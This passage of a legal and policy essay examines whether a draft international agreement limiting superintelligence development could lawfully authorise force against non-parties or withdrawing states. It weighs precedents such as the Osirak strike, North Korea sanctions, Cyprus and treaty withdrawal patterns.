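Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but they usually mean an attack that another state has decided to make. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. A defender of the third premise could reply that Israel would have had later chances to stop an Iraqi bomb, while nobody might be able to stop a superintelligence once it existed. That is the draft's best argument,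 but no court has accepted such a broad version of self-defence.

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention also limits this conclusion, because a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It would allow only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The parties may lawfully refuse to sell such chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties. But they cannot make it unlawful for India to own such chips if India never joined.

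A state that has left is in a different position, because it once agreed to Article XV. The other parties could argue that it accepted the risk of Protective Actions as a duty that survives withdrawal, which Article 70 allows. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter duties prevail over those in any other treaty. A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers dispute whether it can consent years in advance to an attack it opposes when it comes.

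Cyprus shows the risk of such clauses. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act solely to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. The MIRI draft's ban on occupation is more explicit, but it would also depend on the attacking state's restraint.

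### What the precedents support

Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. In October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. The sanctions were binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the council bind every UN member, so they applied whether or not North Korea was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution did not authorise military force.

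A similar resolution would be the safest legal basis for acting against a country that left an AI agreement. It would need votes from nine of the council's 15 members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The council could therefore act against Brazil, but not against the United States or China unless that country allowed it. Sanctions can also weaken after the council agrees to them. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions on North Korea.

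The draft's commentary also lists the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that powerful states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they are weak evidence that the law allows it, because no government has officially admitted to Stuxnet and Russia and China condemned both bombing campaigns. Strikes can also push a state towards withdrawal, as they led Iranian legislators to propose leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026.

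### Deterrence and its limits

Scher and colleagues reply that deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They argue that states will take protective measures against a mortal danger whether or not a treaty mentions such measures, and that writing them into the treaty makes the consequences of a breach clear and lets negotiators add safeguards. The parties would also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, which could keep a strike on one data centre from starting a wider war.

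The idea predates the draft. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war between nations.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that any such agreement can be enforced. They argue that states break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian rivals would use an American promise of restraint to catch up. They also expect governments and companies to refuse inspectors the deep access to models and code needed to check compliance.

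The claim that states cheat when their security is threatened is too general, since many states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. Even North Korea, which badly wanted them, did not test one until 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But doubt about enforcement is much stronger when the violator is a major power, because bombing a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. When Russia invaded, the other two sent money and arms but did not go to war with Russia.

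Deterrence would therefore work best against the states least important to frontier AI. If the United States or China withdrew, the parties would have to rely on sanctions, export bans and its fear that the other would resume training too. Negotiators could keep the useful part of Article XII by limiting it to measures lawful without the target's consent and by promising to take any case for force to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues would probably object that a veto there would leave nobody with permission to stop a superintelligence.

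### How often states leave, and whether others follow

Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal partly because they fear that one country's exit and race to superintelligence would lead others to leave too. Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted about 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the UN since 1945. That is fewer than one for every three agreements over about six decades, and many of these agreements have dozens of members. Some states left an old convention only because they had joined a revised one.

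Helfer's total covers everything from labour standards to shipping, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds for an AI agreement. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945 to understand why states leave. They found that exits by other members were one of the factors linked to a state's decision to leave. This link does not prove that one exit causes the next, because several governments may leave in response to the same event. The five states that left the landmine convention, for example, were all responding to Russia.

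In individual cases, other states have sometimes followed one that withdrew and sometimes not. No state has followed North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia announced in quick succession in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, only Burundi did so. By contrast, France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, and the United Kingdom and the EU followed in 2025.

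Whether other states follow a withdrawal probably depends most on whether it makes membership more dangerous for them. North Korea's neighbours could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. Members of the Energy Charter Treaty left mainly because they thought it protected fossil fuels, a concern that depended little on whether others stayed.

A compute ceiling between rivals looks more like the limits on missile defence. The day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear warhead reduction treaty that had not yet entered into force. If the United States left an AI agreement and kept its chips, China would have a strong reason to resume large training runs at once, although it could not lawfully do so until its own notice period had ended.
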